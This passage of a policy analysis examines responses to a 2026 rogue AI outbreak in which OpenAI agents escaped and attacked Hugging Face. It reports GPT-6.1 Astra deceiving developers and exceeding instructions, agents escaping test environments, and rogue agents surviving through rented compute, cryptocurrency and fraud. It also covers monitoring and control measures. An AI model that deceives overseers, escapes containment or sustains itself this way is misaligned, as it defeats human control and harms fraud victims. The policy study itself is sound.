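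Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way. The distinction is fair, but AI developers make many decisions before anyone deploys AGI, and a first outbreak could affect any of them. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

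The winner also seems unlikely to take everything. OpenAI, for example, expects open models to approach the abilities of today's best models. A rival might attack the leader's project before it could win. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, already deters countries from trying to dominate through AI. That threat could restrain a race after an outbreak, but a government that mistook an accident for a bid for dominance might carry it out.

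Tan's basic model has no regulator or liability. If the leader alone had to pay a $50 billion penalty when its AI failed, the value above which leading beats following would rise from $12.5 billion to $25 billion. To make the leader as cautious as someone who cared equally about both sides' losses, the penalty would have to be twice D, or $200 billion before the warning. Guaranteeing the follower 40 percent of the benefits would have the same effect.

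Tan wants developers to deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy an AI without an independent safety certificate. He concedes that nobody could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but even a smaller sum would raise the threshold. Despite Tan's general conclusion about warning shots, they can therefore change the race if they lead governments to change what developers stand to gain or lose. The SAFE AI draft, for example, would make American developers liable for unintended harm, though it could not bind a rival in China.

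### How Sputnik led to a buildup

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, and well-informed Americans already knew that Soviet scientists were making rapid progress. But people could see that a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

The federal government responded mainly with money. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, proposed a national science agency with a first-year budget of $33.5 million, but Congress gave the National Science Foundation only $3.5 million in its first full year. The foundation's budget was about $40 million in fiscal 1958 and $134 million in fiscal 1959. In 1958 the government also founded NASA and the agency now called DARPA. That September, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided roughly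 $1 billion over several years for student loans, science teaching and other education.

NASA's spending grew from about $400 million in 1960 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it made up more than 4 percent of the federal budget. Sputnik was only one reason for this increase, since the Soviet Union had also sent the first person into space in 1961 and President Kennedy had promised to put a man on the Moon.

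Sputnik fits Kingdon's theory well because people had already been asking for more spending on science and education for years. The remedy also gave money to universities, companies and the armed forces, and required almost nobody to stop doing anything. Fear led many American politicians to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 it had only a handful ready for use, fewer than the United States. Restraint came later, for example in a 1967 treaty that banned nuclear weapons in orbit.

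American and Chinese officials could each treat an AI outbreak like Sputnik, as evidence of a rival's success, even though it would more likely show that a developer had failed. If the agents used an altered Chinese model, Americans might take the agents' skill as proof that China was catching up, which would strengthen some senators' argument that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. If the agents came from an American company, officials in Beijing might be more impressed by how easily the agents had beaten everyone's defences than by the company's carelessness.

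### What OpenAI changed after the break-ins

AI companies' conduct since July 2026 is a small test of the race models. Right after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored some of this work under tighter controls.

A second shock came within weeks, on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's safety framework required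 it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI had published the first version of that framework in December 2023, so this part of its response was ready beforehand.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models the company meant to release. The company was also keeping its largest planned run on hold and had further isolated its experiments from the internet and from one another. New monitoring software is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity.

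Monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A competitor that skipped it could do more research for the same money, which is the kind of pressure Tan describes. OpenAI monitored its models anyway and accepted delays to its research. This is evidence against the simplest version of the race model, but it is weak because a two-week pause is unlikely to decide who builds AGI. The company also had self-interested reasons for caution, including a damaged reputation and the risk of lawsuits.

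### A call to slow down and a lawsuit

Some people in the industry asked for a coordinated slowdown. In July senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They wanted the American government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

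Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California. They argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also accept the companies' right to ask Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

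The suit shows a practical obstacle to restraint, whether or not the plaintiffs win. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two competitors can escape a race only by changing course together, but American antitrust law may forbid companies to arrange this privately. The plaintiffs have a point, since companies could use safety as an excuse to cut costs and avoid competing with one another. But the plaintiffs would still have to show that four executives' public support for an idea was an agreement.

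A government could remove much of the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself. Amodei had anticipated this and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, "or at least enable" them. Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a legal waiver. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

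OpenAI also asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, dated 9 September, its chief global affairs officer called for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards on when to slow or stop development (Lehane, 2026). He endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to support. He also wanted Congress to focus on a few leading developers and leave most open-weight models alone. That would limit the burden on smaller companies but do little about agents running on open weights.

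### One model shelved and others released

Despite these calls, OpenAI kept releasing models. It launched GPT-6 Astra in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Sol and Luna came out the week after the subscribers filed their suit, so there was little sign of the slowdown the subscribers feared.

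Safety problems did stop the next release. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. Two days later, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

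Shelving a nearly finished product is expensive, and OpenAI's competitors had not agreed to hold anything back in return. But the decision delayed OpenAI's next release only briefly, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Keeping GPT-6.1 from customers also didn't necessarily make it safe inside the company, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running. Jain acknowledged this by saying that development had to be safe both inside the company and for customers.

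OpenAI has therefore shown real but limited restraint since July. It paused some experiments and withheld one model while it continued to build stronger ones. After an outbreak, other developers might do the same, and each could truthfully say it had slowed down for safety even though AI as a whole was advancing almost as fast as before.

### Whether defenders need stronger AI

The best argument for continuing AI development is that defenders need capable AI too. Lehane cites Greg Brockman's idea of a "defenders window", a limited period when the most advanced models can help people strengthen important systems before attackers have anything similar. If the leading developers stopped during that period, others would eventually catch up, and defenders would lose their advantage. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

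This argument is strong when rogue agents are about as capable as the defenders' best AI, but much weaker when they run on older open weights, because defenders then already have better models. In the television-box outbreak, defenders mainly lacked a way to reach the owners and update the devices. Many victims of Code Red and WannaCry had not installed available patches, and a stronger model that found more flaws would have added to the patches they left uninstalled. A government could give many more defenders access to existing models, and pay people to install patches, without speeding up the development of new models.

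Stronger AI can also add to the danger it is supposed to reduce. A model that deceives its developers and exceeds its instructions, as GPT-6.1 did, would be a poor defense against rogue AI. If the agents in an outbreak came from the most capable model in the world, defenders would have no better model to use against them. They would then have the strongest reason to build a successor, but they would have to build it before they understood why they had lost control of the last one.

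## Restricting compute rental, agent payments and open weights

A government that did not want to slow AI development could still make it harder for rogue agents to rent computers, move money or obtain better models. The United States has tried versions of all three restrictions for other reasons, without much success. It proposed identity checks for cloud customers in 2024 but apparently never finished the rule. It sanctioned a cryptocurrency service and lost in court. It wrote an export control on AI model weights in January 2025, never enforced it, and repealed it in November 2026.

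### Checking who rents a computer

Cloud companies rent out computing power by the hour, often to anyone with an email address and a working payment card. A know-your-customer rule would make them verify a customer's identity first, as banks do. An AI agent with money would then have to forge an identity, steal one or find a person to open the account.

Identity checks have been an obstacle for AI models. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research on AI and cryptocurrency, describes tests in which models could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves but had particular trouble with identity verification. Newer models can probably forge documents better, but they might not need to. Agents can already hire people through a website called RentaHuman, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues note in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026).

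On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify who their customers were, much as banks do, according to the law firm Blank Rome. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) explains that the proposal carried out two presidential orders, one from January 2021 on malicious cyber activity and President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Commerce could also have barred particular foreigners from American cloud services, and providers would have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that might help with cyberattacks. Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024) notes that the proposal covered even free trials. But it was mainly about foreign customers, so an agent with a stolen American identity might have been able to rent compute more easily.

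Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026, almost three years later. President Trump has revoked the 2023 order, but he issued the 2021 order himself in the last days of his first term, so the department may still have the authority to finish the rule.

Cloud companies would pay for the checks and risk punishment for mistakes. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* warns of significant civil and criminal penalties. Amazon or Microsoft could absorb these costs more easily than a small hosting company, and hosts not covered by the rule would gain customers. Honest customers would lose some privacy. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, that cloud identity checks conflict with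 privacy rules.

### A faster rule with a different target

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to American AI chips, with Chinese companies in mind. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a chip seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on the government's scale of chip performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s.

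Rogue agents could stay far below that threshold. The sixty thousand television boxes in the earlier example had the combined output of one or two H100s, so the agents on them could rent several hundred times as much computing power without reaching it. The agents also would not have a headquarters in China or anywhere else.

How quickly Commerce acted is more relevant to an outbreak than the rule itself. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department used a 2018 law to skip the usual public comment period. The 132-page rule took effect within days of its announcement. Commerce could not use the same law for everything, but it has already collected comments on the 2024 identity checks, so it might be able to finish them quickly if an outbreak gave it a reason.

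### Agents that already have a server

Identity checks could reach agents on rented servers if cloud companies had to check existing customers as well as new ones, but agents that failed the checks could move elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others or go to another country. The 2024 proposal would not have covered an independent host in a country such as Moldova.

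Providers could compare records to catch customers who split their work among them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains how they would calculate each customer's total computing, by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips. Providers would probably have to share this information for the audits to work. The plan has them report only twice a year, which is often enough to catch a company training a large model over several months, but agents that double in number every few days would have left long before the next report.

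Identity checks could help even if some agents get past them. Qu and colleagues observe that a population of agents survives if new copies start faster than defenders shut old ones down. Suppose agents start 100 copies a day on rented servers and defenders shut down 60. If identity checks block half of the new copies, the population shrinks by 10 a day. But if the agents respond by hijacking 15 machines a day, it grows again, by five a day.

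Agents that pay to use an AI company's model are easier to trace than those that run their own. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes tracing such agents to their owners through the company that runs the model, which logs every request against an account. This method also works for open-weight models that a hosting company runs for its customers, but not for agents that run a model on their own or stolen machines.

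An agent can also use the account of someone who knows nothing about it. METR (2026), the research group that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, disclosed that in March 2026 attackers stole a key to its account with an AI company and used about $600,000 worth of the company's models over three weeks. METR did not notice, partly because it often runs very large tests and partly because the company had given it free credits. Verifying METR's identity would not have stopped the attackers, since METR was a genuine customer.

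### How agents can pay

A program can hold a cryptocurrency wallet because the wallet requires only a secret key, not the legal identity needed for a bank account. By 2026 an agent could use such a wallet to buy access to AI models through services such as OpenRouter, and some cloud companies sold computing power for cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues also describe two newer systems, x402 and Google's AP2, that let machines start payments by themselves. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that an AI that can obtain cryptocurrency can obtain almost any other resource, because cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services.

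An agent can support itself if its expected income covers the cost of running its model, using other online tools, renting servers, making payments and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. An agent with that income running that model would have about $32 a week left for its other costs. If a restriction on payments forced it to give a fifth of its income to a middleman, it would keep about $160, which is less than the cost of running the model.

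The two figures come from different systems, and the blogging income comes from a LinkedIn post, so the exact margin is not very reliable. In a test of freelance work that Qu and colleagues also cite, leading agents completed only 2.5 percent of projects, though models have improved a good deal since. Fraud might pay better than blogging or freelance work.

If the agent steals its computing power, it has almost no costs and can survive without income. Payment restrictions could still protect the people it tries to rob, but they would not shut it down.

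### Asking agents for identification

Several proposals would extend identity checks from people to agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, in which a company would establish who is responsible for an agent, what the agent can do, how much it may spend, whose instructions led to each action, and who can stop it or reverse a payment. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would require agents to register as a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp", before taking economically significant actions. Businesses would have to check the registration and might share liability if they failed to.

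Neither proposal is law. They would help honest companies identify whose agent did what, and would create steady work for firms that sell identity checks. People who use agents to shop or book travel would face more refusals. Some already do, since United Airlines decided in November 2026 to block customers' AI agents because of cyber threats.

The obvious way for a rogue agent to get around a registry is to pose as a person. Under the A-corp proposal, people shopping online would go through the same checks as today. The rule would therefore work best where those checks are already strict, such as at banks, and worst at small online shops that accept cryptocurrency.

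### The sanctions on Tornado Cash

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, which pools many people's money and pays it out to new addresses, making its source hard to trace. According to Morgan Lewis (2024), the Treasury said the service had hidden the movement of more than $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. The sanctions barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, including through its website and its listed wallet addresses.

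Companies subject to American law complied. Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, froze any of it held at the listed addresses. Use of the mixer fell, but nobody could shut it down because it relied on smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain, and the developers had permanently given up the ability to change them.

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the service, and on 26 November 2024 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favour. Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions* that the Treasury's power covered property, and the court decided that smart contracts nobody could change were not property. According to the law firm BCLP, the court reasoned that no one could control the contracts or stop other people from using them. BCLP adds that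 the ruling may not protect services whose operators keep some control. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

Prosecutors could still charge the people involved, as Reed Smith pointed out at the time. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

A rogue agent with no owner could cause the same legal trouble. Sanctions law deals with the property of foreign countries and people, and the agent would be neither a country nor a person. There might also be no developer like Roman Storm to prosecute. The money in the agent's wallet would be simpler to deal with, because much of it would belong to fraud victims, and police could seize it if they could gain access to it.

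Whether the authorities could get at the agents' money depends on the currency. Companies that issue dollar-based currencies, such as Circle, can freeze them, and an American law of July 2025, due to take effect by January 2027, requires issuers to be able to do so on a lawful order. Nobody can freeze Bitcoin in the same way. Agents that learned this would quickly exchange their dollar-based currency for Bitcoin, and police would then have to catch them at the exchanges or at the companies they paid. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control of this kind "affects prevalence, not existence". This fits what happened to Tornado Cash, but it understates how much prevalence matters, since ten thousand agents can rob many more people than a hundred can.

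### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights has a working copy, and deleting the original doesn't affect that copy. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, notes that some developers also release their code and training data, but an agent can run the model without the training data.

In a 20 November report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese open-weight models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Huawei and ZTE equipment in American networks. That equipment was in particular places, but people can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into other products that don't mention where it came from. The committees also warned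 that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu (also called Z.ai) with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

Some government departments have banned Chinese open-weight models, but American companies may still legally use them, according to a July CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor used these models for work such as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The models are cheap and easy to adapt, so a ban would raise these companies' costs and benefit developers that sell access to closed models.

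The House report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, September 2026) described legislation with a similar purpose. Members of Congress who favour this approach want Americans to switch to different open-weight models rather than use fewer of them. That might reduce dependence on China, but a rogue agent could run just as well on an American model.

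The export control that Commerce repealed in November would not have changed this, because it covered the weights of some very powerful models but exempted published ones. A ban on publishing new American weights would need a new rule or law, and its opponents would probably argue in court that publishing a model is speech.

An American rule against publishing open weights would also leave foreign developers free to publish. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. No American rule about publication would have prevented that. China's government could do more, and the committees cite reports that it has considered restricting foreign access to its most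 advanced models. But they also quote an official Chinese policy of building an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

Agents already running on open weights would keep their model whatever governments did, but a restriction on publishing new weights could limit how much better they became. If developers everywhere stopped publishing stronger models, the agents on the television boxes could upgrade only by improving their own model or stealing another. Over five years, that might matter more than anything done about servers or payments. Most of the benefit would disappear if even one capable developer kept publishing.

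### The model Hugging Face could use

After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading models hosted by other companies. This meant sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on the company's own computers, which also kept stolen passwords and the attacker's data inside the company.

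Press accounts gave the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, a larger role than Hugging Face did. Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) both wrote that the company had used it to detect the attack. In its disclosure, Hugging Face says AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack, but does not name the model used. It mentions GLM-5.2 only for analysing the attack log afterwards.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts security. OpenAI's agents were running with some safeguards off, while the investigators could not use providers' models for the analysis. If a law had banned open weights the year before, Hugging Face would have had to do the analysis more slowly or persuade a provider to make an exception over a weekend.

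Hugging Face makes money from hosting open models, so it has an interest in this argument, although it also said the episode was no reason to drop safeguards on hosted models. AI companies could also remedy the lockout by approving security teams in advance to use models with fewer restrictions. But large companies would get this access first, and a small firm under attack might still find an open model quicker to obtain.

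### A rule on hacking tools that hit defenders

Governments made a related mistake in 2013, when they tried to keep surveillance software away from repressive regimes. During the Arab Spring, people learned that Western companies were selling governments software to spy on dissidents. Britain and France then persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinates export controls, to include "intrusion software" in those controls (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

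The group defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and that either takes data or makes a program carry out outside instructions. Members agreed to control the tools that create and operate such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. They were aiming at the kits that companies sold to police and spies. Security researchers use much of the same technology to find flaws and show software companies how an attack works.

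The American version made the problem worse. In May 2015 BIS proposed requiring licences for commercial products that test a network's defences, and potentially for any exploit (code that uses a flaw) that a researcher sent abroad or showed to a foreign colleague. The proposal had no exception for research. The EFF, a digital-rights group, pointed out that Britain had implemented the same agreement without controlling exploits themselves. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the proposal was "overbroad" and "vague" and would harm American defenders. Symantec, FireEye and other security companies objected that the definition covered some of their own protective products, which also change how other programs run.

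After many complaints, BIS withdrew the proposal. American negotiators failed to change the international wording in December 2016 but succeeded a year later. The new text exempted technology that people share to report flaws or respond to an attack. BIS did not publish a US rule on the revised controls until October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The rule included a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports. The European Union had applied the controls since 2015, but Hinck notes continuing revelations that European companies were selling surveillance kits to Middle Eastern dictators.

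A ban on AI models that can write exploits would have the same fault, because defenders need to write exploits to understand an attack. Researchers got the 2015 proposal withdrawn because BIS had asked for comments before it took effect. If Commerce issued an emergency rule about AI models as quickly as it did November's chip rule, defenders could object only after it applied to them, possibly in the middle of an outbreak. Officials could reduce that risk now by adapting the 2017 exemptions for flaw reports and incident response.

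### Which restriction would pass and which would work

The restrictions below are ranked twice, first by how likely they are to pass and then by how likely they are to reduce the number of rogue agents already running or the harm they do. In both rankings, 1 is the most likely.

| Restriction | Political feasibility | Effect on agents already loose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for compute rental | 1 | 2 |
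| Controls on agent payments | 2 | 1 |
| Limits on publishing open weights | 3 | 3 |

Identity checks for cloud customers are the most feasible restriction because the US Commerce Department has already written a proposal and probably has the authority to finish it. Under Kingdon's theory, a remedy that is already prepared is more likely to be adopted. A fairly small number of companies would carry out most of the checks, and few voters rent servers. Payment controls would affect far more people and businesses, including AI companies that want their agents to shop. The cryptocurrency industry would also fight any rule that covered private wallets.

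Payment controls would have the most effect because they can reach further. When card networks put pressure on a few banks, spam sellers in many countries lost their accounts. American cloud rules would not apply to an agent that moved to an independent foreign host. Payment controls would also help against agents on stolen machines, because those agents still have to collect money from the people they defraud. But if nearly all the agents ran on servers from three or four large American cloud companies, identity checks would be more effective, since those companies could switch the agents off the same day.

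If they are broad enough to matter, limits on open weights rank last on both counts. They would anger businesses that depend on cheap models, and they would do nothing to the copies already in use. A narrow ban on Chinese models in government work would probably pass more easily than anything in the table, because members of both parties distrust China and few companies would lose much. But it would have almost no effect on a rogue AI outbreak, and an alarmed Congress might pass it first and consider the problem solved.

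A government could restrict both compute rental and agent payments fairly quickly. In the television-box outbreak, the agents would then lose most of their rented servers and some of their income from fraud. But the boxes would keep running the agents' model in people's homes, where the agents don't pay for rent or electricity.

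## Whether small outbreaks would dull public alarm

If rogue agents stayed on television boxes for years, most people would hear of them only occasionally, when a fraud made the news and defenders dealt with it. Small, contained outbreaks like these could either raise public alarm or dull it.

Small outbreaks might reassure people. If so, those who knew about a contained outbreak would consider a large one less dangerous than they otherwise would have, and would be less willing to accept burdensome precautions. Small outbreaks might instead make the danger credible, because rogue AI would no longer be an abstract idea. People would then worry more and accept more precautions. The effect might also differ between groups or change as outbreaks recur.

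### Hurricanes that missed

The evidence that small outbreaks might reassure the public comes mostly from research on near misses. Dillon's *Close encounters* defines a near miss as an event in which a person faces a real prospect of disaster but escapes by chance, such as when a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city.

In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published an experiment in which students, NASA staff and NASA contractors judged a project manager. Each participant read one version of a story in which the manager's decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants tended to rate the near miss as a success, even though luck had prevented a failure.

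Dillon and Tinsley later studied decisions about floods and hurricanes with Matthew Cronin, comparing people whose scenario included an earlier near miss with people whose scenario did not. According to Newswise, the near-miss group bought less flood insurance, and some bought none. In the second part of the study, people who had escaped by chance before were also less willing to evacuate. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters who took part made the same mistake.

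Dillon believes that a near miss changes how bad people expect the next event to be, not how likely they think it is. If that is right, repeating the odds of a serious rogue AI outbreak would do little to counter the reassurance people take from a small one. They could accept the odds and still expect the next outbreak to be as harmless as the last.

A near miss can make people more or less careful, depending on how they interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a summary of 2012 research by Dillon's team, which found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur (a "resilient" near miss, in Dillon's terms). They were more careful when they saw the same event as a disaster that almost happened (a "vulnerable" one). In a later hurricane experiment, people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer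 precautions than people who read about no near miss or about one with obvious signs of harm. The harmless near miss made them more optimistic but did not change their general appetite for risk.

Officials could give either a reassuring or an alarming account of the television-box outbreak, and both would be true. They could say that internet providers and payment firms had removed 90 percent of the agents within a month, or that the agents had reached a million homes before anyone noticed and people lost little only because the agents were running a weak model. Whichever company or agency spoke first would have some influence over which account people remembered.

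These experiments may not fit a first outbreak very well. People already know before a near miss that a hurricane can destroy a house, but many doubt that rogue AI could do serious damage, and a small outbreak might be the first thing to change their minds.

### How alarm fades after real disasters

Worry also falls after real storms. In 2019, researchers surveyed 871 residents of flood-prone areas during the five days when Hurricane Dorian threatened Florida. After the storm missed the state, they surveyed 255 of the same households again and found that people were less worried about flooding. One would expect worry to fall once a storm has gone, so this is weak evidence that the near miss itself made people complacent.

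Alarm fades even after a real disaster. New policies under the American flood insurance programme rose by 53 percent in the year after Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans in 2005, but were back at their old level by 2008. Gallagher (2013) compared records of large regional floods across the United States with insurance records and found that the number of insured households jumped in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to where it had started.

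A decline in alarm after a small rogue AI outbreak would not by itself show that the outbreak had reassured anyone. Alarm would have to fall below its level before the outbreak, or at least below the level among similar people who had never heard of it.

Gallagher also found that people learn from disasters that happen to others. In communities that had not flooded but shared a television market with one that had, flood insurance take-up rose by about a third as much as in the flooded communities. This weakly suggests that an outbreak in one country might make people in another more careful.

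### Whether people stop listening after false alarms

A false alarm is a warning with no disaster after it. A near miss also ends without disaster, but the danger was real, and people often confuse the two. An article from AIHA, an American association for workplace health specialists, argues that most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens, and that few besides safety professionals see them as warnings beforehand.

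Studies of hurricanes and tornadoes give mixed support to the common fear that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that season, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave. But Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false.

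The people who left South Carolina could see on television that Bertha had hit their neighbours, which probably made it easier to forgive the forecasters. AI researchers who warn of an outbreak that never comes may have nothing similar to point to, especially if the evidence is in a company's private records. The Conficker warnings for 1 April 2009 are a closer comparison, since journalists lost interest when nothing visible happened that day. General warnings about rogue AI don't name a date, so they can't be publicly proven wrong in the same way, though people may get tired of them too.

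### What NASA learned from flights that came back

Organisations can also learn the wrong lesson when luck spares them from harm. Between 1990 and 2007, American airlines became safer after their own accidents but tended to overlook near misses whose danger was less obvious. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a much worse example, NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they worried that the O-rings sealing the rockets' joints might fail. Managers overruled them. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died.

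Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights and openly reported them. But each of those shuttles had returned safely, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. An organisation departs from its own safety standard so many times without disaster that the departure becomes the standard. A book extract in Literary Hub treats it as a form of the near-miss fallacy, in which each lucky escape only delays the final disaster.

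Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They stress that it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, since the people who approved the Challenger launch were competent and sincerely believed it was safe. NASA had once expected engineers to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 engineers who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe.

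Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this kind of drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from earlier successes, safety information that does not reach the people in charge, and regulators who become too close to the industry. They find all four in AI development. Their example of weak oversight is the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the American aviation regulator. AI companies that choose their own auditors under September's voluntary accord could create the same problem.

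OpenAI's record fits the theory only in part. One of its teams saw agents reaching the internet in May 2026, but senior staff did not understand how serious this was, an example of information failing to spread within a company. After the Hugging Face break-in, however, the company paused some training, and it paused again when agents escaped in September. A company that had come to regard escapes as normal would probably have carried on. The clearest sign of normalization would be a later escape of similar seriousness that led to no pause.

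The paper's three cases are also well known because they ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Other organisations may have drifted just as far and then noticed, or avoided disaster indefinitely through luck.

The absence of disaster can be evidence of safety, so they go slightly too far in calling that inference logically invalid. Suppose people think defences against rogue AI are equally likely to be strong or weak, and that strong defences contain 95 percent of outbreaks while weak ones contain half. The chance that the next outbreak gets out of control is then 27.5 percent. If defenders contain three in a row, people should be about 87 percent confident that the defences are strong, and the chance that the fourth gets out of control falls to about 11 percent.

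That reassurance is reasonable as long as the fourth outbreak resembles the first three. It would be a mistake if the agents had since switched to a much stronger open-weight model, because the defenders' record would come from fighting weaker models. NASA made a different mistake when it counted flights that landed safely with damaged O-rings as simple successes, even though the damage was evidence of danger.

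### A story most people had not heard

The most direct evidence that an incident can make the danger credible comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they are reacting to a message as they listen. Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

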